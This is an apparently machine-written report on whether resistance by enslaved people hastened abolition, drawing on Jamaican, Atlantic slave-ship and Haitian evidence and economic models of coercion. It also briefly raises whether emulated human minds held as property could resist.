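# Slave resistance as a cause of abolition, and whether emulated minds could resist

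## Slavery, resistance and emulation: what is being asked

From the sixteenth century to 1888, European empires, and later the independent states that replaced some of them in the Americas, held Africans and their descendants as property. Many worked on plantations, which were large estates that grew sugar, coffee, cotton or tobacco for sale overseas. The owners were called planters. Plantation slavery ended within a century, first in the French colony of Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) in 1793 and last in Brazil in 1888.

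Enslaved people resisted slavery throughout its history, and historians still disagree about how much their resistance contributed to abolition. Drescher and Emmer's *Who Abolished Slavery?* (2010) presents part of this debate, over whether to credit the resistance of enslaved people or the work of pressure groups, parliamentarians and armies. In the lead essay, *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery*, the historian João Pedro Marques shows how widely the two accounts can differ. Thomas Clarkson, a British campaigner writing in 1808, pictured antislavery as a river of ideas, fed by European and North American writers until it was unstoppable. UNESCO, the cultural agency of the United Nations, commemorates abolition each year on 23 August, the day a huge revolt broke out in Saint-Domingue in 1791, and has called "the captives and slaves themselves" the first fighters for abolition. Marques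 thinks UNESCO's account is badly overstated.

Evidence cannot easily settle who deserves the credit for abolition. Whether resistance hastened emancipation is a narrower question and easier to answer. Emancipation here means the legal freeing of people already enslaved, and resistance hastened it if it came earlier than it would have without resistance.

The other question, which is much more recent, is whether human minds copied into computers and treated as property could revolt, strike or flee in anything like the way enslaved people did. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson imagined an economy full of copied minds working for a living. He thought revolt unlikely among people who live and trade together, but pointed out that slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled, and he warned against treating the copied minds as property.

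### Who could end slavery, and when

In most of the plantation colonies, the people who profited from slavery did not have the power to abolish it. Planters dominated the colonial assemblies and wrote the local slave laws, but Parliament in London could override the British assemblies, and whichever government held Paris could legislate for the French islands. The Danish crown ruled its three small Caribbean islands through a governor. The United States and Brazil had no distant parliament to appeal to, and slaveholders sat in their national legislatures.

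| Date | Place | Who acted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 1793 | Saint-Domingue | French commissioners proclaim freedom in the colony, two years into a revolt |
| 1794 | French colonies | The National Convention in Paris votes to end slavery in all of them; Napoleon reverses the policy in 1802 |
| 1807 | British Empire | Parliament outlaws the British slave trade from Africa |
| 1833 to 1838 | British colonies | Parliament votes for abolition in 1833; the law takes effect in 1834, and a period of compulsory "apprenticeship" ends in 1838 |
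| 1848 | French colonies | A new republican government in Paris abolishes slavery for the second time |
| 1848 | Danish islands | The governor proclaims emancipation during an uprising |
| 1865 | United States | The states ratify the Thirteenth Amendment after the Civil War |
| 1888 | Brazil | Parliament passes, and the princess regent signs, a law ending slavery at once |

Britain's 1807 ban on the slave trade stopped British ships from carrying new captives across the Atlantic, but it freed nobody already working on a plantation. *Demographic trends in late-slavery Jamaica, 1817-32* (Ward, 2022) describes what followed. From 1816, Britain's slave colonies had to register their enslaved people, as a check on illegal imports. In 1823 the government began supervising "amelioration", meaning milder treatment that would prepare people for freedom at an unspecified date. Parliament voted to free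 them in 1833.

### What counts as resistance

Open revolt, in which a group of enslaved people takes up arms, burns estates, or collectively and publicly refuses to obey, leaves the most written records. Everyday resistance is quieter and covers slow work, feigned illness, broken tools, theft and short absences. Flight means leaving an owner's control, whether for a few days or for good, alone or with hundreds of others. Some who fled founded communities beyond the planters' reach, whose members historians call maroons. Strikes are hard to classify as either everyday resistance or revolt, since a mass refusal to work could begin as a wage demand and end in gunfire.

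The record of a conspiracy that never became a revolt usually consists of confessions, and Marques points out that interrogators generally obtained these under torture. White colonists probably invented some of the plots outright.

He also objects to historians who treat every act on the list, from poisonings to suicides, as an attack on slavery as an institution. He seems right about motives. A woman who slips away for three nights to see her children on another estate may have no opinion about abolition. But her owner loses three days' work whatever her reason for leaving, so the motive behind an act of resistance doesn't determine its effect.

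### Four routes from resistance to the law

Resistance, whatever its motive, could end slavery most directly by force. If enslaved people defeat their owners and the troops sent to help them, slavery ends in practice, even if it remains legal. To do this, they must win a war, or at least hold territory long enough that a government prefers to recognize the result.

Resistance can also contribute to abolition by raising the cost of slavery. An enslaved worker is worth owning as long as the value of the work exceeds the cost of food, overseers, guards, and losses to flight and sabotage. Higher costs don't necessarily lead owners to free anyone. The obvious response for a planter whose workers keep running away is to sell them at a lower price or hire more guards. Cost ends slavery by itself only if enslaved workers become nearly worthless to their owners. Smaller increases can still matter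 politically, because owners with less to lose may fight abolition less hard or settle for less compensation.

Resistance could also change the minds of distant lawmakers. A member of Parliament who owned no plantation would lose little by emancipation, but his government paid for the regiments that put revolts down. A revolt might persuade him that slavery would never be safe, and he might be disgusted by how the colonists punished the rebels. Fear and sympathy would both incline him to vote for emancipation, but they leave different evidence in speeches and letters.

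Resistance also provoked a backlash that worked against abolition. After a revolt, legislatures passed harsher slave codes, and people who had been lukewarm about slavery could decide that any talk of freedom was an incitement to murder. Any estimate of what resistance achieved has to subtract these effects.

### Testing a claim of cause

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. Marques quotes the historian Nelly Schmidt, who holds that a slave rebellion preceded and precipitated every French, English, Spanish, Danish and Dutch emancipation act. He replies that this is true only if "precede" can mean by decades or even centuries, and that in most countries no revolt meaningfully preceded the decree. Even a revolt shortly before emancipation would be weak evidence that one caused the other. James Mahoney, a political scientist who studies how to find causes within a single case,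 calls this kind of check a hoop test, meaning one that can seriously weaken a claim but can't confirm it. An abolition campaign can also help cause a revolt. On Ward's account, the Baptist War (the Jamaican revolt of 1831 to 1832) broke out partly because news had arrived that British campaigners were now demanding immediate emancipation. He says Parliament then abolished slavery to prevent another revolt.

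What decision-makers said is better evidence, but their public statements can mislead. A minister speaking in public has reasons to exaggerate the danger of revolt, to frighten waverers, and reasons to play it down, to avoid seeming to give way to violence. Private letters and cabinet papers deserve more weight. A memorandum in which a colonial secretary told a colleague that the bill must pass before the next rising would come close to what Mahoney calls a smoking gun, which is evidence that strongly supports a claim if found but does not refute it if absent.

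Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that researchers who cannot run an experiment can test a proposed cause only by comparison, either with an imagined version of the same case in which the cause is missing or with other real cases that lack it. His reason is statistical. A study's degrees of freedom equal the number of cases, minus the number of explanatory variables, minus one. A historian with one emancipation and one explanation therefore has 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, and can conclude nothing without more cases, real or imagined.

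Places that had slave revolts differed from places that didn't in other ways too. They might have had more enslaved people per colonist, or more missionaries. If those differences also affected the date of emancipation, a comparison would wrongly attribute their effect to the revolts. Comparing one British colony with another can't show whether revolt changed the date, because a single act of Parliament freed people both in colonies that had seen great revolts and in colonies that had seen none. The comparison has to be between empires and nations, of which there are only a handful.

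That leaves the imagined case, in which the revolt never happened. A historian who says that a revolt brought emancipation forward is already assuming that it would otherwise have come at some later date, so it's better to state that date and defend it. Many historians dislike imagined cases. Fearon cites the British historian A. J. P. Taylor, who thought that guessing at events that never took place was no part of the job. The evidence for a date might be the trend of votes and petitions before the revolt, or what owners were doing with their money. Ward, for example, finds that survival rates among Jamaican infants and young children improved considerably in slavery's last years. He infers that slaveholders were looking after children who would not be productive for years, and so expected slavery to last much longer than it did. This is decent evidence of what planters believed, but they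 could have been wrong about what Parliament would do.

### Necessary, sufficient, hastened

A hypothetical example may help to distinguish three claims. On an island, 100,000 people are enslaved under laws made by a legislature across the ocean. Antislavery campaigners win a few more seats at each election and are on course to pass an emancipation bill in 1850. In 1840 the enslaved people revolt. Troops crush the revolt within a month, but it alarms enough legislators that the bill passes in 1842.

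The revolt hastened emancipation by eight years, which, ignoring births and deaths, spared the islanders 800,000 person-years of slavery. It was neither necessary for emancipation, which was coming anyway, nor sufficient, since without campaigners in the legislature the same revolt would have brought only more troops. *The Logic of Historical Explanation in the Social Sciences* (2009) lists five types of cause that historians use. The island's revolt fits the type called INUS, an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. The combination here is a revolt plus a legislature already half persuaded.

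Marques says it is generally impossible to establish a "direct, necessary or sufficient correlation" between slave uprisings and emancipation laws. Even if he is right about necessity and sufficiency, the revolts could still have brought emancipation years earlier. He needs his other argument, about timing, to show that they did not.

Ordinary usage suggests that bringing an event forward counts as causing it. *Event-causation* (Bennett, 1987) describes a forest that would have burned in May but for heavy April rain, and that burns in June when lightning strikes. Nobody says that the rain caused the fire, though there would have been no fire in June without it. We readily say that the lightning did, without asking whether the forest would have burned some day anyway. People generally treat what hastens an event, but not what delays it, as its cause. So if the invented revolt had frightened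 the legislature into shelving the bill until 1855, it would be odd to credit the rebels with emancipation.

Bennett allows exceptions. For example, a disturbance in a church stops a wedding but also affects a witness, who brings the couple back together months later, so the disturbance both delayed a marriage and helped to cause one. A revolt could similarly provoke a savage slave code that stalls reform for some years and then turns opinion against the planters.

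The effect of resistance also depends on how much of it we imagine away. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) reports that decades of debate have cast doubt on any simple rule of the form "without this event, no effect". A standard difficulty is a backup cause that would act if the first did not. Without the 1840 revolt, the islanders might have risen in 1841. The bill would then have passed at nearly the same time, and the first revolt would look unimportant. Without any resistance, or any expectation of it, the law might not have passed until 1850. Historians who disagree about revolts are sometimes imagining away different amounts of resistance.

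### Emulated minds

An emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. In Hanson's version, researchers learn how small units of the brain, such as cells or synapses, respond to one another, then record every unit and connection in one person's brain and run the model on a computer. They need not understand how the brain thinks, much as a programmer can move old software to a new machine without knowing how it works. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish emulation from simulation, which matches outputs without the same inner causes. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary would imitate the style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation's operator can copy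 it, creating two identical minds that become different as their experiences differ. Its speed depends on the hardware. At 260 times human speed, a figure from one of Hanson's worked examples, an emulation would live through about five years in a week.

A snapshot is a saved state of an emulation from which an operator can start identical copies. Hanson called these backups and thought of them mainly as a benefit, since a mind with a recent backup could survive the destruction of its body. In a reset, the operator deletes a running emulation and replaces it with a fresh copy of an earlier snapshot, which remembers nothing that happened since. Whoever runs the computers can pause, copy, reset, inspect or delete the minds on them. This report calls that power hardware control. No planter ever had anything like it, and nobody has it yet, because no human emulation exists. Feng, Lyu and colleagues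 (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain contains, but they built the model from brain scans and had the program regenerate its synapses by rule, so it does not reproduce any particular person's brain.

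## Everyday resistance and the cost of controlling enslaved people

Planters controlled enslaved people by paying others to watch them. A large sugar estate employed white overseers and bookkeepers. Under them were drivers, usually enslaved men with authority to whip the rest. If these men lost control, planters could turn to the militia and then the army. Most resistance made this supervision more expensive without threatening to overthrow it. Enough extra expense could in principle have made slavery not worth keeping.

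### Slow work, sickness and custom

In 1816 Matthew Lewis, an English novelist who had inherited two Jamaican sugar estates, visited one of them and stopped the whipping. His *Journal of a West India Proprietor* (1834) records that the estate's weekly sugar output fell from thirty-three hogsheads (large barrels) before he arrived to twenty-three within a fortnight, and soon afterwards to thirteen. One day the women refused to carry away the crushed cane, which Lewis considered one of the easiest jobs on the estate, and the mill had to stop. One Saturday he counted forty-five people in the estate hospital, of whom his medical staff thought about seven were ill. Nearly all the others left on Sunday, their free day.

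Lewis put this down to selfishness, and a modern reader might call it a strike, but fatigue could also explain it. Sugar mills ran day and night during the harvest, and people who had kept up that pace under the whip would slow down as soon as they safely could. An exhausted person with one free day might well prefer to spend it at home, so the Sunday walk-out does not prove that they were shamming.

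Owners and their employees wrote most of the surviving records, and they tended to record both refusal and exhaustion as laziness. Historians read these entries according to their own assumptions. *Fugitivity and marronage and the study of sex work* describes how early twentieth-century histories often repeated racist ideas that Africans were naturally incapable of freedom, while historians from the 1960s onward looked for struggle and often stressed heroism. Estimates of what resistance cost owners need to separate refusal from exhaustion, because overwork would have slowed people down even if nobody had resisted.

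Sabotage is also hard to distinguish from carelessness. Frederick Law Olmsted, a northern journalist who toured the American South in the 1850s, saw that planters issued hoes and other tools so heavy that he thought they added at least a tenth to the work. The planters told him that lighter tools wouldn't last a day in the hands of enslaved workers. Some of that breakage was surely deliberate, but some was probably ordinary carelessness by people using things they didn't own and couldn't profit from.

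Resistance is easier to identify when enslaved people stated their demands. Around 1789, about fifty people enslaved at Santana, a sugar mill in Bahia in north-eastern Brazil, killed the overseer and fled to the forest with part of the mill's equipment. After the mill had stood idle for two years, they sent the owner a written offer to return if they were given Fridays and Saturdays to work for themselves, smaller daily quotas of cane, a say in choosing their overseers, and the right to sing and play without asking permission. The owner pretended to accept, and the authorities arrested the leaders when they returned.

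The Santana rebels were bargaining over things that many enslaved people in the Americas already held by custom, such as a garden plot, a free day and a market to sell in. They did not ask for freedom. These customs cost owners little, since they could give people land and time instead of food, but withdrawing them was dangerous. When Antigua's legislature abolished the Sunday market in 1831 without allowing another day for it, protests followed and cane fields burned. In *From Rebellion to Revolution* (1979), the historian Eugene Genovese lists the sudden loss of privileges, hunger and extreme severity among the usual triggers of more or less spontaneous revolts, which he says only sometimes grew into warfare against particular injustices.

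### Flight and the maroons

Running away cost an owner more than slow work did, because he lost the worker as well as the labor. The risk of escape depended heavily on geography. According to Khan (2022), captives became more valuable the further traders took them from home, because their chances of escaping or revolting fell with distance.

Distance may also help to explain why the plantations were in the Americas. *The Costs of Coercion* (Behrendt, Eltis and Richardson, 2001) describes early European attempts to set up plantations on the Gold Coast of West Africa. The Europeans gave up after enslaved workers escaped, neighbouring peoples rebelled and African merchants competed fiercely. Literary Hub's *How Indigenous West African Communities Resisted the European Slave Trade* recounts how people who had escaped on São Tomé, a Portuguese sugar island off the African coast, built fortified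 settlements in the forest and raided isolated farms until the Portuguese dropped their plans to bring in more settlers. Resistance in Africa thus helped to keep plantation slavery from taking root there, and planters took it across the Atlantic instead.

People escaped in the Americas too, wherever mountains, swamps or forest could hide them. Genovese describes maroon wars as attempts to withdraw from slave society and rebuild an older social order, which the maroons often thought of as African though it was in fact new. A community with that aim could make peace with the planters if they left it alone.

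By the 1730s two groups of maroons in Jamaica, one in the west under a leader named Cudjoe and one in the eastern mountains, had fought the colony's militia and British soldiers to a stalemate. The colony made peace with both groups between 1739 and 1740. The treaties recognized the maroons as free and gave them land, including 1,500 acres for Cudjoe's people. In return the maroons agreed to help the colony against foreign invaders and rebels, to let white residents live among them as the governor's representatives, and to hand over future runaways, for which the colony would pay them.

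The treaties gave several hundred maroons the freedom they had won by force, almost a century before Parliament freed anyone else in Jamaica. But escape became harder for people still on the plantations. The mountains had been a refuge, and the maroons, who knew them best, now earned rewards for catching runaways.

### Tacky's revolt

The colony called on the maroons in 1760. That April, a group of enslaved people in the parish of St Mary, led by a man named Tacky, seized guns and powder from a small fort and moved from estate to estate. Soldiers, militia and maroons hunted them down, and a maroon marksman shot Tacky dead. Other risings followed across the island, and New Frame's *Vincent Brown on slave rebellions and American war* (2020) dates the end of the fighting to June 1761. By the usual count, about sixty white people were killed, some five hundred black people died in battle, by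 execution or by suicide, and the colony transported roughly five hundred more off the island.

In *Tacky's Revolt*, Brown (2020) treats these events as part of a larger Atlantic conflict in which wars in Africa supplied the slave trade, which in turn carried warfare to the Americas. One of the book's main figures is Apongo, a leader of the risings in western Jamaica, whose owner, a naval officer, called him Wager. If Brown is right, some of the rebels whom the planters had paid to import were veterans with experience of command.

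Edward Long, a planter who wrote a history of Jamaica, drew a cruder conclusion and blamed "Coromantins", the colonists' name for captives from the Gold Coast. *Thinking About Denial* quotes his account of the punishments. The authorities hung two of the St Mary leaders, Fortune and Kingston, alive in irons in the town of Kingston. Fortune lived seven days, and Kingston survived until the ninth day. Long wrote that people thought the rebels' outrages justified the cruelty, as a warning to others.

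The Jamaican assembly responded with harsher laws, including a ban on obeah, the spiritual practice whose oaths and charms had helped unite the rebels. Planters had just seen about the worst that resistance had yet done to a British colony, but they judged that sugar was still worth it and kept buying people. In 1765 some members of the assembly proposed a higher duty on captives from the Gold Coast, but the proposal failed. The island's enslaved population roughly doubled between the revolt and the end of the century.

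### Revolts at sea

It's hard to measure what resistance cost a plantation, but historians have tried to estimate its cost for slave ships. *Resisting Slavery*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of an article by David Richardson, reports that European shipping records covering more than 27,000 voyages show at least 485 violent collective acts between about 1650 and 1860. Of these, 392 were revolts on board and 93 were attacks from the shore by Africans who were apparently free.

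Dividing 392 revolts by 27,000 voyages gives a rate of about 1.5 percent. Behrendt and his co-authors estimate that 8 to 10 percent of voyages had some form of insurrection, and Eltis (2007), in *A Brief Overview of the Trans-Atlantic Slave Trade*, puts major rebellions at about one voyage in ten, but PsyPost's *The collective action problem helps explain lack of revolts* gives 2 percent as the most reliable estimate.

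The low figures appear to count only the revolts that left a trace in the records. Buckwalter (2009), in *A Master's Care and Dilligence Should Never be Over*, finds 27 recorded revolts against 2,053 British slave ships between 1713 and 1743, or 1.3 percent, and warns that these are some of the worst-documented decades of the trade. The high figures are based on the French port of Nantes, where the logbooks are good and about 8.6 percent of returning ships had met a revolt or an attack. The Nantes rate includes attacks from the shore, and Nantes captains may have bought captives in more rebellious regions than other traders, so one in ten could be somewhat too high for the trade as a whole. But 2 percent is almost certainly too low, since reaching it means counting every voyage with a missing or thin record as peaceful.

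Almost two-thirds of the revolts that Behrendt and his co-authors studied broke out while the ship was still in African waters. Hardly any ended with the rebels home and free. Most of the rebels died on board or were recaptured by European or African slavers. Even when one of the few successful ships got back to Africa, local traders often seized the people on board and sold them again.

The frequency of revolts also varied widely by region. Captives from Upper Guinea, the coast from Senegambia to what is now Liberia, made up about 10 percent of the people shipped but took part in 40 percent of the revolts. Captives from the Congo basin and Angola made up nearly half of those shipped but took part in only a tenth of the revolts. Richardson suspects that slave raiding broke down political order in Senegambia, so that local rulers began selling people whom custom had protected, and these people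 fought back.

Marcum and Skarbek (2014), in *Why didn't slaves revolt more often during the Middle Passage?*, think that causes of this kind matter less than the problem of organizing a revolt. Every captive gains if a revolt succeeds, but those who start it risk torture and death, so each has a reason to let others go first. They looked at 5,946 voyages between 1750 and 1775 and found that revolts were more likely on ships with fewer captives, where people could watch one another and it was harder to hang back. A shared language and culture also made it easier to organize, so captains deliberately bought people from different regions.

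Behrendt and his co-authors also find more revolts on less crowded ships and on ships with women and children aboard, but they explain it differently. Crews chained the men and thought women harmless, so women moved about more freely, often near the crew's weapons, which they could pass on. Revolts may also have caused some of the lower crowding, since a ship that had a revolt while still loading could lose captives in the fighting and sail with fewer people.

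Ship owners paid for the risk of revolt whether or not their own ship had one. They hired more sailors, in some cases twice as many as the ship would otherwise have needed, and built the barricado, a wooden wall across the deck that the crew could shoot from behind. They could also insure against losses from revolt, and Hope (2023) compares thirteen French policies that covered slave ships and the people on them. Insurance spread the losses among traders but didn't remove them, because underwriters who expected revolts had to charge for them.

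Higher costs per voyage raised prices in the Americas, so planters bought fewer people. Richardson estimates that without revolts traders would have shipped about 600,000 more Africans in the long eighteenth century, and a million more over the whole history of the trade. Eltis estimates that 12.5 million people did leave Africa, so the trade was about 7 percent smaller than it would have been.

Any such estimate depends on what share of a ship's crew was there to guard captives and how strongly planters reacted to price, and historians know neither precisely. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Some of the benefit to one region also meant harm to another, because traders who avoided Upper Guinea and Gabon bought more people elsewhere. They made exceptions when war disrupted the other markets, as it did between 1751 and 1775.

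Even so, a million people is an enormous effect for revolts that nearly always failed. The rebels themselves gained almost nothing, and the people spared from the slave ships had no way of knowing that they might have been taken.

### Threats, rewards and the cost of watching

On land, owners could respond to resistance by changing how they made people work. They could always threaten pain or offer something the worker wanted, such as money, better food, a free day or eventual freedom.

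Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, argues that the better way to manage enslaved workers depends on the task. Some work mainly needs effort, which an overseer can see at a glance. Gang labour, the usual system on sugar plantations, relied on this. According to the National Humanities Center, planters divided cultivation into simple tasks that field hands did in lock-step, under the eye of an overseer or a driver with a whip. Other work needs care, as when a man boiling sugar has to judge when it will crystallize. An overseer can't see care, and a frightened worker may be worse at it. Fenoaltea uses this difference to explain how owners managed people in different trades and whom they freed.

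An invented example shows how an owner's choice between rewards and threats depends on the cost of watching workers. Suppose a worker produces goods worth 10 a year with effort and 6 without it, and costs 3 to feed and house. The worker would need a reward of 2 to make the effort willingly. The owner can instead pay for enough watching to make threats work. This costs 1.5 per worker in a cane field, where one driver can watch a whole gang, and 5 in a workshop, where someone would have to stand over each person all day.

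| What the owner does | Owner's profit in the cane field | Owner's profit in the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the worker alone | 6 − 3 = 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 |
| Watches and threatens | 10 − 3 − 1.5 = 5.5 | 10 − 3 − 5 = 2 |
| Pays a reward | 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 | 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 |

The owner uses force in the field and rewards in the workshop. The owner switches from force to rewards when watching costs 2, the same as the reward.

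Using force in the field gains the owner only 0.5 more than paying the reward would, and it leaves the worker worse off by 2. Their combined loss of 1.5 is the cost of watching the worker. The owner disregards this loss because the worker bears it.

If the field hands resist and the cost of watching them rises from 1.5 to 3, force would leave the owner 4, so he starts paying rewards instead and makes 5. The workers gain the rewards, but the owner loses only 0.5 and still owns them. However much harder they become to watch, his profit stays at 5 unless they can also push up the reward. He would do better with free workers only if he could hire them for less than 5 a year, with their food and housing coming out of that wage. This is perhaps the main reason to doubt that everyday resistance could have ended slavery by itself. It pushed owners to grant garden plots and free days long before freedom.

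The example assumes that the worker can't leave. In *Why Were Workers Whipped?*, Chwe (1990) argues that employers inflict pain on workers whose alternatives are bad, since a worker with somewhere better to go would leave an employer who beat him. Chwe thinks this explains why factory owners in the industrial revolution beat children and not adults.

Chwe treats those alternatives as fixed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, object that coercion consists largely in making the alternatives worse. In their model an employer first spends money on what they call "guns", which includes guards, patrols and friendly courts as well as actual guns. He then offers terms. A worker who refuses gets whatever life elsewhere is worth to her, ū, minus the harm g that the employer can do her as she leaves. A worker who accepts chooses a level of effort a, between 0 and 1,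 which is also the probability that the job succeeds. She accepts only if

a·w − (1 − a)·p − c(a) ≥ ū − g

where w is the reward for success, p the punishment for failure, and c(a) what the effort costs her.

Each extra unit of guns (g) makes refusing the job one unit worse for the worker, so the employer can cut the reward for success by one unit and she will still accept. He pays that reward only when the job succeeds, which happens with probability a, so each unit of guns saves him a on average. He therefore buys guns until the last unit costs him a. Coercion is worth more to him when he wants more effort, because he would have to pay the reward more often. Force and effort therefore rise together, while the combined welfare of employer and worker always falls. A better alternative for the worker reduces both force and effort, because the employer gets less effort from a worker who can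 go elsewhere and so has less use for guns.

Flight enters the model through ū. A runaway may reach freedom, which is worth ũ to her, or fall into the hands of another employer who uses force, with probability γ. Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive

ū = ũ − (γ / (1 − γ))·G

where G is the average amount of coercion in the economy. If half of all runaways end up with another such employer, γ is 0.5 and the alternative to staying is worth G less than freedom. If nine in ten do, it is worth 9G less. Average coercion rises as γ rises, so making escape harder also makes life harsher for people who never try it. The Jamaican treaties fit this closely. By turning a refuge into a force of slave-catchers, they lowered the value of running away for every enslaved person on the island, including those who stayed where they were.

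In the model, workers also have a motive for sabotage unrelated to abolition. A worker who becomes more productive on her owner's estate attracts more coercion, so she gains by staying unskilled and may even gain by damaging his equipment. But she benefits from learning skills she could use elsewhere, because they improve her alternatives. Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer this as another explanation for Fenoaltea's observation that slavery was rarer in work needing care. If such work requires skills that take years to learn and are useful only to one owner, enslaved people have good reason not to learn them.

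### Whether the costs weakened slavery

The best evidence that the costs of resistance limited slavery comes from the sea and the African coast, where resistance reduced the slave trade and helped to keep plantations out of Africa. But the smaller trade did not necessarily weaken slavery in the Americas. Higher shipping costs raised the price of enslaved people already there, so their owners had more to lose from emancipation.

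The evidence that slavery stayed profitable is strong. Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's *Time on the Cross* (1974) claimed that slave plantations in the American South were 40 percent more efficient than free farms in the North, and that planters relied on coercion less than people had supposed. Econlib's *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought* reports that both historians and economists objected to the book. One objection was that the efficiency figure came from 1860, an exceptionally good year for cotton. Few economists now doubt, however, that slavery was profitable for slave owners.

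Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model helps explain how coercion can be profitable without being efficient. Force can extract more work, and so more output per person, while making people worse off overall. They point out that gang labour disappeared in the South after emancipation, which had puzzled Fogel and Engerman. If gangs had simply been a better way to farm, planters could have paid free people to keep working in them. The disappearance is less puzzling if people had only ever done such work under threat.

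The main evidence for the British colonies is *Econocide* (1977), by Seymour Drescher, who later co-edited *Who Abolished Slavery?*. He argued that the slave colonies were growing, and were as important to British trade as ever, when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. He concluded that Britain damaged a thriving business for non-economic reasons. His argument is more convincing for 1807 than for 1833, when sugar prices were much lower. Even then, Ward's infant survival figures suggest that Jamaican owners were acting as if they expected to go on owning people for many years.

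Eltis makes a similar point about the end of the whole Atlantic slave trade, which governments suppressed while slave prices were rising to record levels. Suppression caused some of the rise by making captives scarcer, but buyers would not have paid those prices for workers they expected to lose money on.

If buyers paid less for people with a record of resistance, the discount might also show what resistance cost owners. Econlib reports that in the American South a "disabled or unreliable" person sold for up to 65 percent less than a prime field hand, but that category combines people who were unable to work with people who refused to. Average prices already reflected any slow work and short absences that buyers expected from everyone, so high prices show that owners could afford this resistance, not that it cost them little.

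Owners could afford to control enslaved people, and sugar planters could get rich, partly because others paid much of the cost. *Slavery and Involuntary Servitude* argues that large-scale slavery needs a powerful state to catch runaways, enforce discipline and put down rebellions. Planters paid their drivers and their share of colonial taxes, but taxpayers in Britain paid for much of the army and nearly all of the navy.

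Slavery remained worthwhile for owners despite everyday resistance and scattered flight. Flight came much closer to changing that when it became a mass movement, during the American Civil War and in the last years of Brazilian slavery. By then, the state was already losing its power to return people who fled.

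## The Haitian Revolution, 1791 to 1804, and its effect on abolition elsewhere

In August 1791 enslaved people rose against their owners in Saint-Domingue, the French colony on the western third of Hispaniola. Over the next twelve years they and their allies ended slavery there, drove out Spanish and British troops, and defeated an army Napoleon had sent to retake control. On 1 January 1804 they declared independence under the name Haiti. According to The Nation's *Of Human Bondage*, the revolution was the only successful large-scale slave revolt known to history.

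Large revolts were also unusually frequent in Saint-Domingue. Historians have identified more than a hundred armed revolts by enslaved people in the Americas, but only about fifteen had a thousand or more enslaved participants. Nearly half of those fifteen broke out in Saint-Domingue between 1791 and 1793, according to *Slave uprisings in french colonies*, a page from the French national library (BnF).

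### A divided colony

In *The Haitian Revolution (1791-1804)*, Popkin (2014) puts the colony's population in 1789 at about 480,000 enslaved people, 30,000 whites and 28,000 free people of color (free people with some African ancestry). Almost nine in ten people were enslaved, and about half of them had been born in Africa. The colony produced roughly half the sugar and coffee that Europeans consumed.

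Free people of color owned between a quarter and a third of the enslaved people and made up most of the militia that kept them under control. But whites refused to treat them as equals. In October 1790 one of them, Vincent Ogé, returned from France and led a small uprising for equal rights. He did not try to recruit enslaved people, and white troops soon crushed it. The colonists executed Ogé and his followers so cruelly that the National Assembly in Paris, which had until then sided with the planters, gave political rights to a minority of free people of color.

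Most white colonists resisted any such concession because they feared it would lead to the end of slavery. By the summer of 1791, the colony's white rulers had fallen out with the people who served in their militia.

### What the insurgents first demanded

Thirty or forty privileged enslaved men planned the rising at secret meetings in August 1791. It began on the night of 22 August on the northern plain, where the largest plantations lay. The rebels killed owners and set fire to buildings. History Today's *Anti-Slavery and the French Revolution* puts the number of people initially involved at about 30,000. Free people of color began a separate revolt in the west at about the same time.

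The rebel generals called themselves soldiers of the king. Morgan (2010), in *Ending the Slave Trade*, finds that enslaved rebels in this period appealed less often to a universal right to liberty than to a freedom they said the king had already granted and the colonists were hiding.

In negotiations with French officials, according to Popkin, the leaders asked for freedom for themselves and their families, and for everyone else to work three days a week for the owner and three for themselves. They did not ask for an end to slavery. One version of the deal would have freed only the leaders and 400 followers. Elsewhere in the colony, people asked for three free days a week, larger gardens or a say in choosing their overseers, much as the rebels at Santana in Brazil had done two years before.

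The Trinidadian writer C. L. R. James, whose *The Black Jacobins* (1938) is the classic history of the revolution, called the leaders' offer an abominable betrayal. The Nation calls this judgment harsh, because maroon leaders had often made similar bargains. The followers may have wanted more than their generals did, since French documents mention general demands for liberty as early as September 1791.

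The colonists refused to make any concession. If they had made one, the revolt might well have ended as the Jamaican maroon wars did, with a few hundred people free and the rest back at work.

### How the war with Spain and Britain led to emancipation

The rebels did not win the war on their own. By late 1792 fresh troops from France had regained control of most of the colony. But revolutionaries in Paris had overthrown Louis XVI that August, and the news split the white colonists into royalists and republicans. Most of the colonists refused to obey the two commissioners France had sent to govern the colony, Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel. The commissioners turned to the free people of color for support.

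In 1793 France went to war with Britain and Spain. The Spanish held the rest of the island and recruited most of the rebel generals. One of these was Toussaint Louverture, who had been born in slavery, gained his freedom before the revolution, and once owned a few slaves. White planters invited the British in.

In June 1793 white opponents of equal rights tried to seize the colony's main city, Cap Français. The commissioners had too few men to stop them, so they promised freedom to any black rebels outside the city who would fight for the republic. The rebels' help saved the commissioners, although much of the city burned down. But most of the black generals still trusted Spain more than France, so between August and October the commissioners extended freedom to every enslaved person in the colony.

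Sonthonax's decree for the northern province is dated 29 August 1793, and Louverture, still a Spanish officer, called for general liberty in a proclamation of the same date. One of them may have backdated his text to avoid coming second. The two were competing for the same soldiers, and by then only general freedom would attract enough of them.

The rebels contributed by surviving as an armed force for two years, so that there was a black army worth recruiting, but they could not have made anyone recruit it. The French commissioners did so because the white colonists had turned on them and two foreign powers were about to invade. Without the war, France would probably have kept sending troops until it had put down the revolt.

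### The French decree of February 1794

The commissioners could free people in Saint-Domingue, but the government in Paris could overrule them. The commissioners sent three deputies to France, one black, one white and one of mixed ancestry, to ask for a general emancipation law. The deputies told the National Convention, the revolutionary assembly that had replaced the monarchy, that only emancipation would keep the colony out of British hands. On 4 February 1794 the Convention ended slavery in all French colonies by acclamation. Georges Danton, one of its leading members, declared that the British prime minister William Pitt "and his plots are done for".

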